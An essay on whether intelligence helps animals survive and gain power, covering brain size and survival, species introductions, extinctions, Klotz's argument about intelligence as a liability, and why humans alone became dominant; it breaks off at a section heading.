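Larger-brained primates reproduce more slowly, which a longer life has to make up for. Song and van Schaik (2025) report in *Slowly but Surely* that a primate species whose relative brain size is one standard deviation larger starts breeding 0.6 standard deviations later and has a birth rate 0.5 standard deviations lower, but its maximum lifespan is only 0.2 standard deviations longer. The largest-brained primates can hardly increase their numbers even in ideal conditions. On these figures alone, natural selection should have acted against large brains in primates.

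Song and van Schaik suspected that the missing benefit was in the survival of the young. Using long-term records of 18 primate species living in the wild with their natural predators, they calculated the share of females that lived long enough to breed. This share was higher in large-brained species, even though they take longer to grow up. An increase of one standard deviation in relative brain size went with an increase of 0.77 in survival to breeding age (on a scale that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%), compared with 0.47 for body weight. The effect was already visible in the first year of life.

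A one-year-old monkey can't have learned much, so its own intelligence probably doesn't explain its survival. Song and van Schaik credit the adults, who feed the young, keep watch and sometimes mob predators. They also mention that a mother whose infants would die without her does best to avoid risks and breed slowly, which could produce long lives and high infant survival even without a large brain. With only 18 species, it is hard to tell these explanations apart.

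The survival benefit also doesn't appear everywhere. Song and van Schaik cite work that found no link between brain size and adult survival in whales and dolphins. This exception matters because whales and dolphins are one of the few lineages in which high intelligence evolved separately. In carnivores that get a lot of help raising their young, larger-brained species have shorter adult lives, although the help may allow them to breed faster.

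### Species that people moved

For centuries people have released animals far from their native range, either by accident or for hunting, farming or company. Some of these populations survived and others died out. If flexible behaviour helps animals cope with unfamiliar food and predators, large-brained species should have survived more often.

| Animals | Introductions studied | Did larger-brained species do better? |
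| --- | --- | --- |
| Birds | More than 600 | Yes |
| Mammals | About 440 | Yes |
| Amphibians and reptiles | 561 | Yes, except in Australasia |
| Fish | 133 | No |

The bird result comes from *Big brains, enhanced cognition and response of birds to novel environment*, a 2005 study by Sol, Duncan and colleagues. Successful birds also tended to be species that often invent new ways of feeding, which suggests that behaviour contributed to their success.

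Sol, Bacher and colleagues (2008), in *Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments*, then studied 66 mammal species. They counted an introduction as a success if it led to a lasting population, and excluded those less than 20 years old. About 77% succeeded. Neither body weight nor absolute brain weight predicted success, but brain weight relative to body weight did, even after accounting for the number of animals released and the range of habitats the species used. From their estimate, a brain 20% larger than expected for the species' body weight would raise a 77% chance of success to between 80% and 83%, depending on the base of the logarithms used in their analysis.

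That is a real but modest advantage, and the number of animals released was the stronger predictor. A small group can die out because its members can't find food or escape new enemies, or through bad luck, such as a storm or a year in which most of the young are male. Releasing more animals reduces the risk from bad luck. Sol and colleagues suggest that a large brain might reduce both risks, since a population that loses few adults each year is less vulnerable to chance events.

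People didn't choose at random which mammals to introduce, but the introduced species had about the same brain sizes as other mammals of their weight. So the result probably doesn't come from people favouring clever animals.

The findings on frogs and lizards support the cognitive buffer hypothesis less than they first appear to. In *Smart Moves*, Amiel, Tingley and Shine (2011) studied 72 species of amphibians and reptiles. Larger relative brain size was associated with success in six of seven regions, but in three of those six the effect could have been zero, partly because almost every introduction in two of them had succeeded. In Australasia, smaller-brained species did better. The researchers suggest that food may be too scarce there to support a large brain.

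Amphibians and reptiles have much smaller forebrains than birds and mammals, and biologists generally consider their behaviour less flexible. Amiel and colleagues point out that larger brains may have helped amphibians and reptiles by sharpening their senses or improving control of their movements. The same could be true of birds and mammals, which is why Barton and Barrett object to measuring intelligence by brain size.

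The ecologist John Drake studied this question in fish after reading the research on birds. According to Practical Fishkeeping's *Brain size not important for invasive species*, he found no effect of relative brain size across 17 species, and the fish that laid the most eggs did worse. University of Georgia's *Ecologist unlocks more of the mystery surrounding invasive species* reports that fish that bear live young or guard their eggs did better than fish that leave their eggs unguarded. Seventeen species are too few to rule out a small benefit from larger brains, though the effect of parental care was large enough to show up in the same sample.

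Brain size may also matter less when all the species have large brains. *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success* compared parrot species seen living free in the mainland United States. Larger-brained species were no more likely to have begun breeding there. Only the time since their first introduction made a clear difference, though the researchers call their analysis cursory.

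All these studies counted populations that established themselves. Whether a species then spreads across a continent may depend more on how fast it breeds.

### Colonisation and stability in wild birds

Some birds reach new places without human help. *Predictable evolution towards larger brains in birds colonizing oceanic islands* reconstructed the brain sizes of 3,492 ancestral birds and found no difference between those that colonised oceanic islands and those that did not. Crows and parrots have reached many islands, but so have pigeons and rails, which have small brains. Island birds today have larger brains than their mainland relatives, but they seem to have evolved them after arriving.

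This is consistent with the introduction studies. Ships carry all species across the sea equally well, so an introduced species' success depends on how it copes after arrival. Birds that colonize naturally first need the wings and stamina to get there, and may differ from other birds mainly in those respects.

Large brains seem to matter more where the weather is unreliable. Comparative studies cited by Fristoe and Botero found that large-brained birds keep steadier populations than small-brained ones when conditions vary. In one of these studies, from 2017, Trevor Fristoe, Andrew Iwaniuk and Carlos Botero also concluded that many birds evolved larger brains before they moved into variable regions. Sayol and colleagues' reconstruction had favoured the opposite order, in which birds moved first and evolved larger brains afterwards. If Fristoe's team is right, large brains helped birds spread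 into these regions, although small-brained grouse live there too.

Steadiness is valuable because populations grow by multiplication. If a population of 1,000 birds grows by 10% in good years and shrinks by 10% in bad ones, it will have about 950 birds after five of each (1,000 × 1.1⁵ × 0.9⁵). If it grows and shrinks by 50% instead, it will have about 240 (1,000 × 1.5⁵ × 0.5⁵), even though the average yearly change is zero in both cases. A species that avoids the worst losses can therefore persist with a much lower birth rate. Song and van Schaik note that large-brained primates also have steadier populations than other primates, which may partly make up for their slow breeding.

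### The extinctions of the last ice age

Between about 115,000 and 500 years ago, many large mammals died out, including mammoths, ground sloths and giant relatives of the wombat. Scientists disagree about how much to blame human hunters and how much to blame the climate. In *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction*, Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues (2022) asked whether brain size affected which species survived. Brains don't fossilise, so the researchers measured the space inside the skulls of 50 extinct species and 291 living ones.

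At the same body weight, the living species had brains 83% larger on average than the extinct ones. This figure combines very different animals, such as sloths and monkeys. Allowing for differences between the major groups of mammals reduced the gap to 53%, and accounting for the whole family tree reduced it to 14%. The 14% figure is the best guide to the effect brain size itself may have had, because it depends least on which branches of the tree happened to lose species.

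Body weight was the main risk factor for extinction, and it explained most of the pattern without brain size. But adding brain size improved the predictions, and being large was less dangerous in large-brained groups. For example, the biggest living elephant weighs about a third as much as the biggest extinct one in the study. But among sloths and anteaters, the biggest living species is the giant anteater, at about 24 kilograms, while the extinct ground sloth *Lestodon* weighed 4.6 tonnes.

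Some of the apparent effect of brain size may really be an effect of where the animals lived. Several of the small-brained groups lived in South America and Australia, where animals had never met humans before and extinctions were most severe. Dembitzer and colleagues suggest that small brains made matters worse for animals that were already inexperienced with hunters and facing a changing climate. Their models allowed for ancestry and body weight but not for continent.

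### Extinction risk today

Studies of living mammals have found nearly the opposite. In 2016 Alejandro Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues analysed 474 species and found that those with larger brains were more vulnerable to extinction. Larger brains raised the risk indirectly, because these species bred slowly, with longer pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters. Brain size had no direct effect across mammals as a whole, but in primates a larger brain directly increased the risk. Eric Abelson also reported in 2016 that large-brained mammals were more likely to be endangered, especially if they had small bodies. However, he later found that among carnivores, those with larger brains were at lower risk.

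Other research also suggests that slow breeding makes species more vulnerable. *Hunting and persecution drive mammal declines in Iran* found that species with smaller litters were at greater risk overall and among large species, but not among small ones. Smeele and colleagues mention earlier work that found longer-lived parrots were more likely to be under threat. According to *Reproductive Biology and Its Impact on Body Size*, slow breeders were more vulnerable during the ice-age extinctions.

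A simple calculation shows that both sets of findings can be true. Suppose a population multiplies by λ each year without hunting, and hunters then kill a share *h* of it. The population shrinks if λ(1 − *h*) < 1, or equivalently if *h* > 1 − 1/λ. A slow breeder that can grow by 5% a year can therefore withstand hunters killing 4.8% of its population each year, compared with 33% for a fast breeder that can grow by 50%.

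Now suppose that cleverness halves an animal's losses to hunters. If hunters would otherwise kill 8% of a population each year, a slow-breeding species that isn't clever declines by about 3% a year, while an equally slow but clever one stays roughly stable. Cleverness can therefore determine which slow breeders survive. But if hunters would otherwise kill 20%, the clever slow breeder still loses 10% and declines, while a fast breeder that isn't clever loses the full 20% and still increases in number. So when fast and slow breeders are compared, the clever species may do worse.

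Most of the animals that died out in the last ice age were large, and nearly all large mammals breed slowly, so the benefit of a larger brain could show. The studies of living mammals include many small species, some of which breed very fast. This would also explain why Abelson found the greatest disadvantage among small-bodied species, where a large brain can mean giving up a high birth rate. The results also differ because many of the large, small-brained species that were easiest to wipe out are already extinct, so they can't appear on a list of species at risk today.

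In 2020, Simon Ducatez and colleagues avoided relying on brain size by using more than 3,800 reports of wild birds finding food in new ways. Species that innovated more were at lower risk of extinction and more likely to have stable or growing populations, mainly because they coped better with the destruction of their habitat. People see common birds more often, and common birds are rarely at risk, so the result depends on how well the researchers corrected for that. But it is closer to a test of intelligence than any study of brain size. It also shows that flexibility helps most when habitat is lost, since a bird can learn to feed in a garden when its forest has gone but may not be able to learn to avoid every other danger.

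### Is intelligence a liability in the long run?

Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, rejects the assumption that general intelligence is a supremely successful adaptation. Klotz argues that people judge success by technology and control over nature, which is bound to favour humans because they are good at both, and that a fairer measure is how long a lineage lasts. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years. Cyanobacteria have existed for around three billion years, horseshoe crabs for 450 million, and crocodiles and their relatives for 250 million, all without general intelligence.

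Klotz also treats mass extinctions as natural experiments. When an asteroid struck 66 million years ago, about three quarters of species died out. Small bodies, varied diets and burrowing or aquatic habits helped animals survive, and mammals' brains grew larger only afterwards. Across mass extinctions, a wide geographic range was the most consistent advantage for a group. Klotz found no sign that intelligence helped in any of them.

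Klotz's argument ends with the "existential risk paradox", which is that intelligence appears to be the only biological strategy that endangers the species that has it. Humans existed for some 290,000 years before they invented farming, and they built nuclear weapons about 10,000 years after that. People can use the same understanding to cure diseases or to engineer plagues, so Klotz considers the danger inherent in intelligence.

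The comparison of ages is the weakest part of the argument. Klotz compares a single species with whole groups of species, the horseshoe crabs and the even larger cyanobacteria. None of the four horseshoe crab species alive today is anything like 450 million years old. Palaeontologists commonly estimate that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, and by that standard 300,000 years is neither long nor short. Clever lineages also haven't existed long enough to match the oldest groups. No family of crows could be 400 million years old yet, however well suited crows were to lasting that long.

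Klotz also chose the examples after the fact. Trilobites and ammonites weren't very intelligent either, and they went extinct, like nearly all species that have ever lived. To find out whether intelligence shortens a lineage's life, we would need to compare how often clever and less clever lineages of similar age and body size die out. Klotz acknowledges the survivorship bias, but replies that at least some unintelligent lineages have lasted an extraordinarily long time. That shows a lineage can last without intelligence, which hardly anyone denies, but not that intelligence is harmful.

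Klotz points out that intelligence is missing from palaeontologists' lists of traits that helped species survive mass extinctions. This is weak evidence that intelligence didn't help, since a trait can be missing because few people have tested it. But in 2021 Christopher Torres and colleagues described the skull of *Ichthyornis*, a toothed bird from before the asteroid impact, and suggested that living birds' ancestors may have survived partly because they had larger forebrains. Klotz cites Gonzalez-Voyer's study of mammals at risk today, but not Dembitzer and colleagues' study of the ice age or Ducatez's study of innovative birds.

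No species in any past mass extinction could store grain for years, build heated shelters or track an asteroid. Klotz concedes this but calls it speculative to suppose that such abilities would help. That is true, but it is also speculative to conclude that they wouldn't. The survival of small burrowing mammals provides very little evidence for either view.

The existential risk paradox is a more serious argument, though other organisms have also damaged the conditions they depend on. Cyanobacteria filled the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to much of the life then and may have helped to freeze the planet. In 1944 the US Coast Guard released 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island in the Bering Sea. By 1963 there were about 6,000, and they had stripped the island of lichen, their winter food. Three years later 42 were left, and the herd eventually died out. Humans seem to be the first species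 that lives on every continent and could still destroy itself everywhere within a few years.

A species can threaten its own existence on this scale only if it has enormous control over its surroundings. So if Klotz is right about the paradox, humans are an example of intelligence bringing both great power and great danger. Klotz measures success by how long a lineage lasts, which does not account for that power.

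Klotz argues that even an AI with the right goals could be dangerous, because general intelligence lets an agent change the world faster than it can foresee the consequences. Most warnings about AI instead concern systems whose goals conflict with those of humans. Klotz concludes that people who want to build generally intelligent systems should have to show that the risks are manageable. If the systems might be conscious, their makers would also owe them a fair chance of a good life, which Klotz says a kind of mind that endangers itself might not have.

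The best objection, according to Klotz, is that greater intelligence also improves foresight and might prevent disasters that no other species could. But Klotz thinks humans have so far created such risks faster than they have learned to control them. This worry is reasonable, although it generalises from one species that has not yet destroyed itself. It also rests on the history of human technology, so the long survival of horseshoe crabs does not strengthen it.

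## Do clever animals control their surroundings or their rivals?

Apart from humans, clever animals have little control over their surroundings or their rivals. Termites, earthworms and beavers have changed far more land than any ape, crow or octopus. In contests between species, the bigger or more numerous animal usually wins, and the cleverer one often loses. Killer whales are the best counterexample, because a short visit from them can empty a feeding ground of white sharks. But they are also much heavier than the sharks, and they usually hunt in groups.

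### How organisms change their surroundings

Biologists call an organism an ecosystem engineer if it creates or alters habitats for itself or other species. A beaver dam turns a stream into a pond, which drowns trees but gives frogs and ducks somewhere to live. A closely related idea is niche construction, in which organisms alter their surroundings in ways that change which traits help them survive. Webbed feet, for instance, help a beaver more in a pond than in a shallow stream.

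Living things can transform their surroundings without intelligence. Cyanobacteria, which have no nerves, began to fill the air with oxygen about 2.4 billion years ago. In 1881 Charles Darwin estimated that in many parts of England, earthworms bring more than ten tons of soil to the surface of each acre every year. Leafcutter ants dig underground chambers where they grow fungus for food, and the ants of one Brazilian nest had dug out about 40 tonnes of soil. In 2018 Stephen Martin and colleagues described some 200 million termite mounds in north-eastern Brazil, spread over an area about the size of Great Britain. The mounds contain around ten cubic kilometres of soil.

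Harvey, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Global diversity and energy of animals shaping the Earth's surface*, counted 608 kinds of land and freshwater animal that scientists have reported reshaping the ground. They estimate that wild animals put at least 76,000 gigajoules a year into this work, as much energy as about 500,000 extraordinary river floods. They estimated the energy stored in the animals' bodies and assumed that 1% of it goes into moving earth each year, so the result depends mostly on how much the animals weigh, not on how much earth they move. By the same method, livestock do about 450 times as much of this work as all wild animals, though livestock have very little control over where they live.

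An organism can change its surroundings greatly without gaining power, because the change may do nothing for it. Oxygen was a waste product of cyanobacteria, and the Brazilian mounds are heaps of soil that termites dumped while digging tunnels. But a beaver's pond protects its lodge from predators, and a leafcutter colony eats the fungus it grows. Beavers and leafcutters have power over their surroundings, but only of one narrow kind. In the 1960s Lars Wilsson found that captive beavers would pile building material on a loudspeaker that played the sound of running water.

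### How much clever animals weigh

A lineage that controlled its surroundings might be expected to turn more of the world's food into its own bodies. In *The biomass distribution on Earth*, Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018) combined hundreds of studies to estimate how much carbon each group of living things contains.

| Group | Billion tonnes of carbon |
| --- | --- |
| Plants | 450 |
| Bacteria | 70 |
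| Insects, spiders and other land arthropods | 0.2 |
| Earthworms and other annelids | 0.2 |
| Molluscs, including octopuses | 0.2 |
| Livestock | 0.1 |
| Humans | 0.06 |
| Termites | 0.05 |
| Wild mammals | 0.007 |
| Wild birds | 0.002 |

The total for all animals could be wrong by a factor of five, but the differences between groups are large. Wild mammals, including apes, elephants and whales, contain about a seventh as much carbon as termites, and wild birds contain one twenty-fifth as much. Humans caused part of the difference by hunting. Marine mammals contained about 0.02 billion tonnes of carbon before people hunted them heavily, which is five times as much as today but still less than half as much as termites.

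Biomass measures abundance better than it measures control. Antarctic krill, a single species of small crustacean, contain about as much carbon as humans do, but nobody would call them powerful. Still, the figures show that no clever lineage except humans has used its intelligence to become very abundant. Humans and their livestock outweigh wild mammals by more than twenty to one. *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* compares travel in a similar way, multiplying each group's weight by the distance it covers.

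### What clever animals build

Chimpanzees in Ivory Coast have cracked nuts with stones for at least 4,300 years, but archaeologists looking for traces of this found little more than broken stones. Chimpanzees also build a new nest of branches almost every night and then abandon it. Some bottlenose dolphins in Florida stir up a ring of mud around a shoal of fish, which then leap out towards the dolphins' mouths. This is a clever way to change their surroundings, but the change lasts only until the mud settles.

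At one site in Jervis Bay, Australia, octopuses have dropped so many scallop shells that a patch of soft sand has become a firm bed where they can dig dens. As many as sixteen octopuses have gathered there at once. This is niche construction, because each generation benefits from the shells that earlier ones left, but the patch is only a few metres across.

Members of the crow family have had a larger effect. Clark's nutcracker, which lives in the mountains of western North America, buries tens of thousands of pine seeds in a good autumn and remembers where most of them are. The whitebark pine depends almost entirely on this bird to spread its seeds. The nutcracker's memory has therefore helped shape forests, though new trees grow only from the seeds it does not eat.

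Elephants change their surroundings more than any of these animals. They push over trees, dig for water and keep woodland open. They are also clever, and at least one has passed the mirror test. But most of these changes come from their weight and appetite. Harvey and colleagues mention that hippopotamuses, which aren't known for being especially clever, wear trails that can start new drainage channels.

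### Chimpanzees against leopards and gorillas

The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* suggests that chimpanzees do not dominate big cats, and field studies support this. In 1991 Christophe Boesch estimated that leopards killed about one in eighteen chimpanzees each year in part of the Taï forest in Ivory Coast. In the Mahale Mountains of Tanzania, researchers have found chimpanzee remains in lion droppings.

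Chimpanzees sometimes win against leopards. At Mahale, a group surrounded a leopard's den, dragged out a cub and killed it. In the 1960s, wild chimpanzees in Guinea used sticks to attack a stuffed leopard that Adriaan Kortlandt had put in their path. A group of chimpanzees is a serious threat to a leopard, but the leopard can wait until it finds a chimpanzee alone.

Chimpanzees have also attacked gorillas, which are much heavier. *Lethal coalitionary attacks of chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) on gorillas* (Southern, Deschner and Pika, 2021) describes two attacks in Loango National Park, Gabon. Researchers had seen the two species meet nine times between 2014 and 2018, always peacefully, and twice they fed in the same tree. In February 2019, 18 chimpanzees met about five gorillas in a thicket. The silverback, the adult male gorilla, knocked a young chimpanzee into the air. About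 nine male chimpanzees and at least one female then surrounded him and jumped on and hit him until he retreated. The chimpanzees seized an infant gorilla, which died. In December, a party of 27 chimpanzees met seven gorillas and killed another infant after the silverback fled.

There is little reason to think the chimpanzees won because they were cleverer. Chimpanzees and gorillas both did very well on Rumbaugh's reward-switching test. According to Southern and colleagues, body size usually decides violent contests between species, but smaller animals can win by joining forces. Wolves have killed black bears this way, and hyenas have killed lions. The researchers acknowledge that their presence may have frightened off the second silverback, since the chimpanzees were used to people and the gorillas were not.

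Mountain gorillas provide further evidence that numbers matter. *Observations of severe and lethal coalitionary attacks in wild mountain gorillas* (Rosenbaum, Vecellio and Stoinski, 2016) reports three cases in which a group attacked a male from outside it. Nobody had seen such attacks until about a quarter of the population lived in large groups with three or more males. The gorillas can't have become much more intelligent by then, but a male in one of these groups had more allies. Three cases are too few to be sure that group size was the cause.

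Even the victories at Loango gave the chimpanzees no obvious control over gorillas. The community's range overlaps with those of seven gorilla groups. The two attacks happened when fruit was scarce, so they may have been attempts to drive off competitors, but they could also have come from the same hostility that chimpanzees show towards neighbouring chimpanzees.

### Ravens and wolves

Ravens benefit from wolves even though they can't defeat them. A raven can't tear open the hide of a dead moose, so it follows wolves and feeds once they have opened the carcass. In 2004 John Vucetich and colleagues estimated that a pair of wolves loses a larger share of its kill to ravens than a large pack does, and suggested that this helps explain why wolves hunt in packs. If they are right, ravens have influenced how a much stronger animal lives. But ravens still have to avoid being bitten, and they can't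 control where or when the wolves hunt.

### Killer whales and white sharks

Every autumn, white sharks gather at Southeast Farallon Island, off San Francisco, to hunt young elephant seals. On 2 November 2009, killer whales from two groups spent just over two and a half hours there. Jorgensen, Anderson and colleagues (2019) report in *Killer whales redistribute white shark foraging pressure on seals* that 17 white sharks with electronic tags all left within eight hours, and 16 of them didn't return that season. Seven went to another seal colony nearly 90 kilometres to the south.

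The seals benefited. Over 27 years, observers in the island's lighthouse saw sharks kill seals about six times per 100 hours of watching. In three years when killer whales came close early in the season or near its peak, the rate fell to between 0.8 and 1.7. The killer whales had great power over the sharks but made little use of the hunting ground they had cleared. Over the whole study, observers attributed 912 kills to sharks and only five to killer whales. Nobody knows whether the killer whales meant to drive the sharks away.

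White sharks have good reason to flee killer whales. *Direct observation of killer whales preying on white sharks* (2022), by Towner, Kock and colleagues, describes a hunt filmed from a drone and a helicopter off Mossel Bay, South Africa. A group of killer whales killed two or three white sharks in about 71 minutes. One whale pushed a shark to the surface and rolled it over, which can leave a shark limp, then bit it near the fins. Another ate what seems to have been a shark's liver. A local cage-diving company had been seeing about three sharks per trip, but it saw none for the next 45 days.

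White sharks have also disappeared from False Bay, about 300 kilometres to the west, but the killer whales' role there is much less certain. *Evidence of cascading ecosystem effects following the loss of white sharks* (2025) reports that surveys have found none since August 2018. Seal sightings have risen since the sharks declined, and some of the fish that seals eat have become scarcer. Killer whales may have contributed to the sharks' disappearance, but nobody has recorded them killing a white shark in the bay. A shark-control programme elsewhere on the coast was killing enough white sharks to reduce the regional population by itself.

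### How much do killer whales owe to intelligence?

Size probably explains a good deal. According to *White Sharks (Carcharodon carcharias) Scavenging on Whales*, the sharks that hunted seals in False Bay averaged 3.5 metres, and only 11% were longer than 4 metres. A male killer whale can be twice that length and about ten times as heavy.

White sharks have much the same effect on smaller sharks. *Disappearance of white sharks* reports that sevengill sharks first appeared at False Bay's Seal Island after the white sharks had gone. The sevengills vanished whenever a few white sharks came back, and returned once the white sharks had left. A large and dangerous enough animal can evidently drive its rivals out of a hunting ground without great intelligence.

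Hunting in groups also helps. Towner and colleagues saw sharks circle tightly to keep a killer whale in view, which works much less well when a second whale is approaching. But in 2023 a male from the Mossel Bay hunt, known as Starboard, killed a young white shark alone in less than two minutes. Groups matter more when the prey is large. In 2019, killer whales off Western Australia killed a blue whale about 20 metres long, which no single killer whale could have done.

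Killer whales do less well against some larger rivals. In winter, groups in northern Norway drive herring towards the surface, pack them into a tight ball and stun them with their tails. *Escalating competition in changing seas* (Jourdain, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) reports that humpback and fin whales joined 128 of the 157 such hunts recorded between 2013 and 2024. These much larger whales swim in with open mouths and swallow part of the ball. Of 71 hunts documented from start to finish, 49% ended immediately after such an intrusion. Killer whales sometimes attack the humpbacks' flippers, but this hasn't stopped the thefts. The humpbacks find the hunts by listening for them, so they may be using intelligence too, but they also have the advantage of size.

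Intelligence probably matters most to which hunting techniques killer whales have. Some populations eat only fish, while others hunt seals, and Save Our Seas Foundation's *Sharks on the menu* describes shark-hunting as a speciality of some killer whales in the Gulf of California. All these animals are large and live in groups, so size and group living can't explain why only some hunt sharks. Learning is a likely reason, although the populations also differ genetically. Scientists had already identified two killer whales that hunt white sharks in South Africa, and Towner and colleagues found that others now do too, but leave open whether they learned from those two.

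Killer whales therefore support a limited version of the view that intelligence brings power. Learning new ways to hunt probably helps a large animal with many allies beat more kinds of rival. Killer whales don't show that intelligence would do much for an animal without size and allies.

### What may hold clever animals back

A defender of the broader view can reply that other clever animals would have great power if their bodies or circumstances allowed it. One commenter on the forum post suggests that elephants and killer whales pass on skills but lack the anatomy to discover fire or farming, and that group size probably matters too. The possible obstacles differ from one animal to another.

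| Animal | Limbs for grasping | Could use fire where it lives | Learns skills from others | Adult weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chimpanzee | Two hands and two feet | Yes | Yes | 30–60 kg |
| New Caledonian crow | Beak and feet | Yes | To some extent | About 0.3 kg |
| Bottlenose dolphin | None | No | Yes | 150 kg or more |
| Common octopus | Eight arms | No | Doubtful | Usually under 10 kg |

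A dolphin can carry a sponge on its snout but can't tie a knot or sharpen a stone. It also has no fire, so it can't cook, harden clay or smelt metal. An octopus handles objects very well, but it has a short life and no parent to teach it, so what it discovers usually dies with it. Crows use tools and can learn from each other, but a 300-gram bird can't fell a tree or fight off a wolf.

Each of these explanations is plausible on its own, but chimpanzees have hands, live on land, learn from each other and are strong. They haven't changed their forests much, and leopards still kill them, so a suitable body isn't enough. Chimpanzees are few, with perhaps a few hundred thousand left in the wild, and they build little on what earlier generations learned.

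### Which of these explanations can be tested?

Researchers can test some of these explanations by removing the obstacle. Kanzi, a captive bonobo, learned from people to gather sticks, light them with matches and cook food. His hands and brain were good enough to use fire once people provided matches and lessons, which suggests that the main difficulty for apes is discovering such a skill and passing it on, rather than carrying it out.

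In Sydney, wild cockatoos learned to lift the lids of household rubbish bins. Barbara Klump and colleagues found that people had reported this in three suburbs before 2018 and in 44 by the end of 2019. It spread first to neighbouring districts, as one would expect if the birds were learning from each other. When residents put bricks on the lids, some cockatoos learned to push them off. Social learning gave these parrots more power to feed themselves, and even let them overcome some of the residents' attempts to keep them out.

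Biologists can study the effect of population size by comparing groups of the same species, as with the mountain gorillas. But they can't assume that an animal has little power because its population is small, since powerful animals also tend to become numerous. Humans were few in number too for most of prehistory.

The small size of crows and parrots explains their lack of power over rivals better than it explains their small effect on the landscape. Ants and termites are far smaller, yet they move enormous amounts of soil because millions of them work together. Even in fights, a small animal can sometimes harm a much larger one. Keas weigh only about a kilogram, but they learned to land on live sheep and tear at their fat. Farmers and bounty hunters responded by killing more than 100,000 keas.

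The idea that water kept dolphins from developing technology is mostly an after-the-fact explanation. Nobody can test it by giving a lineage of dolphins hands and dry land and watching how it evolves. Fire doesn't burn underwater, but apes, crows, parrots and elephants all live on land, and none of them makes fire in the wild. Living in water may be enough to rule out technology like ours, but we can't know whether it is what stopped dolphins.

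A deeper problem is that almost any clever animal without power can be explained away by its limbs, habitat, body size, numbers or lack of teachers. The claim that intelligence brings power is testable only if someone names the obstacle first and predicts what should happen without it. For example, if chimpanzees are vulnerable to leopards because they have too few allies nearby, leopards should kill fewer of them in communities that travel in larger parties. If the problem is a lack of weapons, chimpanzees that regularly use sticks and stones should be safer than those that don't, even in parties of the same size.

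## Why did humans become dominant when other clever animals did not?

Humans probably became dominant because they combined clever minds with knowledge built up over many generations. Cleverness alone doesn't explain the timing, because human brains reached their modern size about 300,000 years ago, when people were rare and apparently lived only in Africa. The growth of knowledge fits the timing better, but it is harder to explain why only humans accumulated so much of it.

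### Brains first, dominance much later

Most of this table's dates for the spread of people come from *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011). The population figures for years before about 1800 are rough estimates.

| Years ago | What happened | People alive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300,000 | The earliest known *Homo sapiens* live in Africa, with brains about as large as today's | Unknown, probably well under a million |
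| 60,000–50,000 | People leave Africa and begin to spread through Eurasia | Probably under a million |
| 45,000 | People reach Australia, and most of its large animals die out within several thousand years | Perhaps a million |
| 13,000 | People live almost as far south as the tip of South America, and most large mammals of the Americas soon disappear | A few million |
| 11,500 | Farming begins in south-west Asia | 1–10 million |
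| 5,000 | People occupy nearly every land habitat outside Antarctica | Tens of millions |
| 200 | Industry begins to spread | 1 billion |
| Today | | More than 8 billion |

Modern-sized brains came about 240,000 years before people spread across the world and almost 290,000 years before farming. Some people reached what is now Israel more than 100,000 years ago, but they don't seem to have lasted there. Living humans vary less genetically than chimpanzees do, which suggests that our ancestors were rarer than those of chimpanzees for much of this time. Neanderthals had brains at least as large as ours, yet they lived only in the temperate parts of Eurasia. *From hominins to humans* (Sterelny, 2011) notes that archaeologists have long debated the delay between modern bodies and modern behaviour.

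But brains can improve without growing. In 2018 Simon Neubauer, Jean-Jacques Hublin and Philipp Gunz reported that the human braincase gradually became rounder and reached its present shape only between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. A better-organised brain may therefore have helped people to spread. It can't easily explain farming, which people began separately in south-west Asia, China, New Guinea and the Americas within several thousand years of each other. These populations had too little contact for a new gene to spread among them, but they all experienced the end of the last ice age, which made the climate warmer and steadier.

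Humans were powerful before they farmed. Australia and the Americas lost more than two thirds of their large mammal genera, while Africa, where animals had evolved alongside human hunters, lost about a fifth. Even if the climate caused some of these extinctions, it can't explain the loss of New Zealand's moas, large flightless birds that disappeared within about two centuries of people's arrival around AD 1300, though those settlers farmed as well as hunted. If hunters caused even half of the earlier losses, a few million people with spears and fire had more effect on other large animals than any ape, crow or dolphin has had.

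They did this with fairly simple equipment. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich point out in *The cultural evolution of technology* that until recently human artefacts weren't obviously more complex than those made by animals with limited minds and no cultural learning.

### Pinker's explanation: the cognitive niche

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *The Cognitive Niche* (2010) that humans can invent ways to exploit other organisms faster than those organisms can evolve defences, an idea he takes from John Tooby and Irven DeVore. Apart from fruit, almost everything an animal eats is part of another organism that has defences, and evolving a way around them takes many generations. A person can invent a trap, or find out how to soak the poison from a root, within a lifetime.

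Pinker attributes this advantage to three abilities. People reason about cause and effect, using rough intuitive theories of objects, living things and other minds. They cooperate with people who aren't their relatives. And they have grammatical language, which lets them combine familiar words into new messages. If a speaker has about ten choices for each word, there are about 10²⁰ possible twenty-word sentences.

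These abilities also make each other more valuable. A person who teaches somebody to fish keeps the skill, unlike one who gives away a fish. Pinker suggests that sharing knowledge encouraged cooperation because it helped the listener a great deal and took the speaker only a few seconds.

The anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon described an armadillo hunt among the Yanomamö of the Amazon that illustrates all of this. The hunters recognised an occupied burrow by the insects around its entrance. They filled it with smoke from burning termite nests, sealed the other exits and dug where they heard movement. After they had dug several holes in the wrong place, one man tied a knot in a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it while the others listened from above. They dug where they heard the knot and found the armadillo. As Pinker says, the hunters had learned some of these techniques from earlier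 generations and improvised the rest.

On this account, other clever animals lacked the right starting point. Our ancestors walked upright, which freed their hands for making and carrying tools. They also ate meat, which is harder to get than leaves, and lived in groups. Chimpanzees have most of these advantages but use their hands for walking. Pinker accepts that nobody can test this explanation statistically, because only one species has entered the niche.

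He does predict that geneticists will find many genes that natural selection favoured for their effects on intelligence, language or social life. One of his examples is *FOXP2*, a gene that affects speech. In 2018 Elizabeth Atkinson and colleagues found no evidence of recent selection on it in a more varied sample of people, though older selection remains possible. Even a long list of such genes wouldn't show that reasoning matters more than culture, since learning from other people also requires a good brain.

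### The rival explanation: the cultural niche

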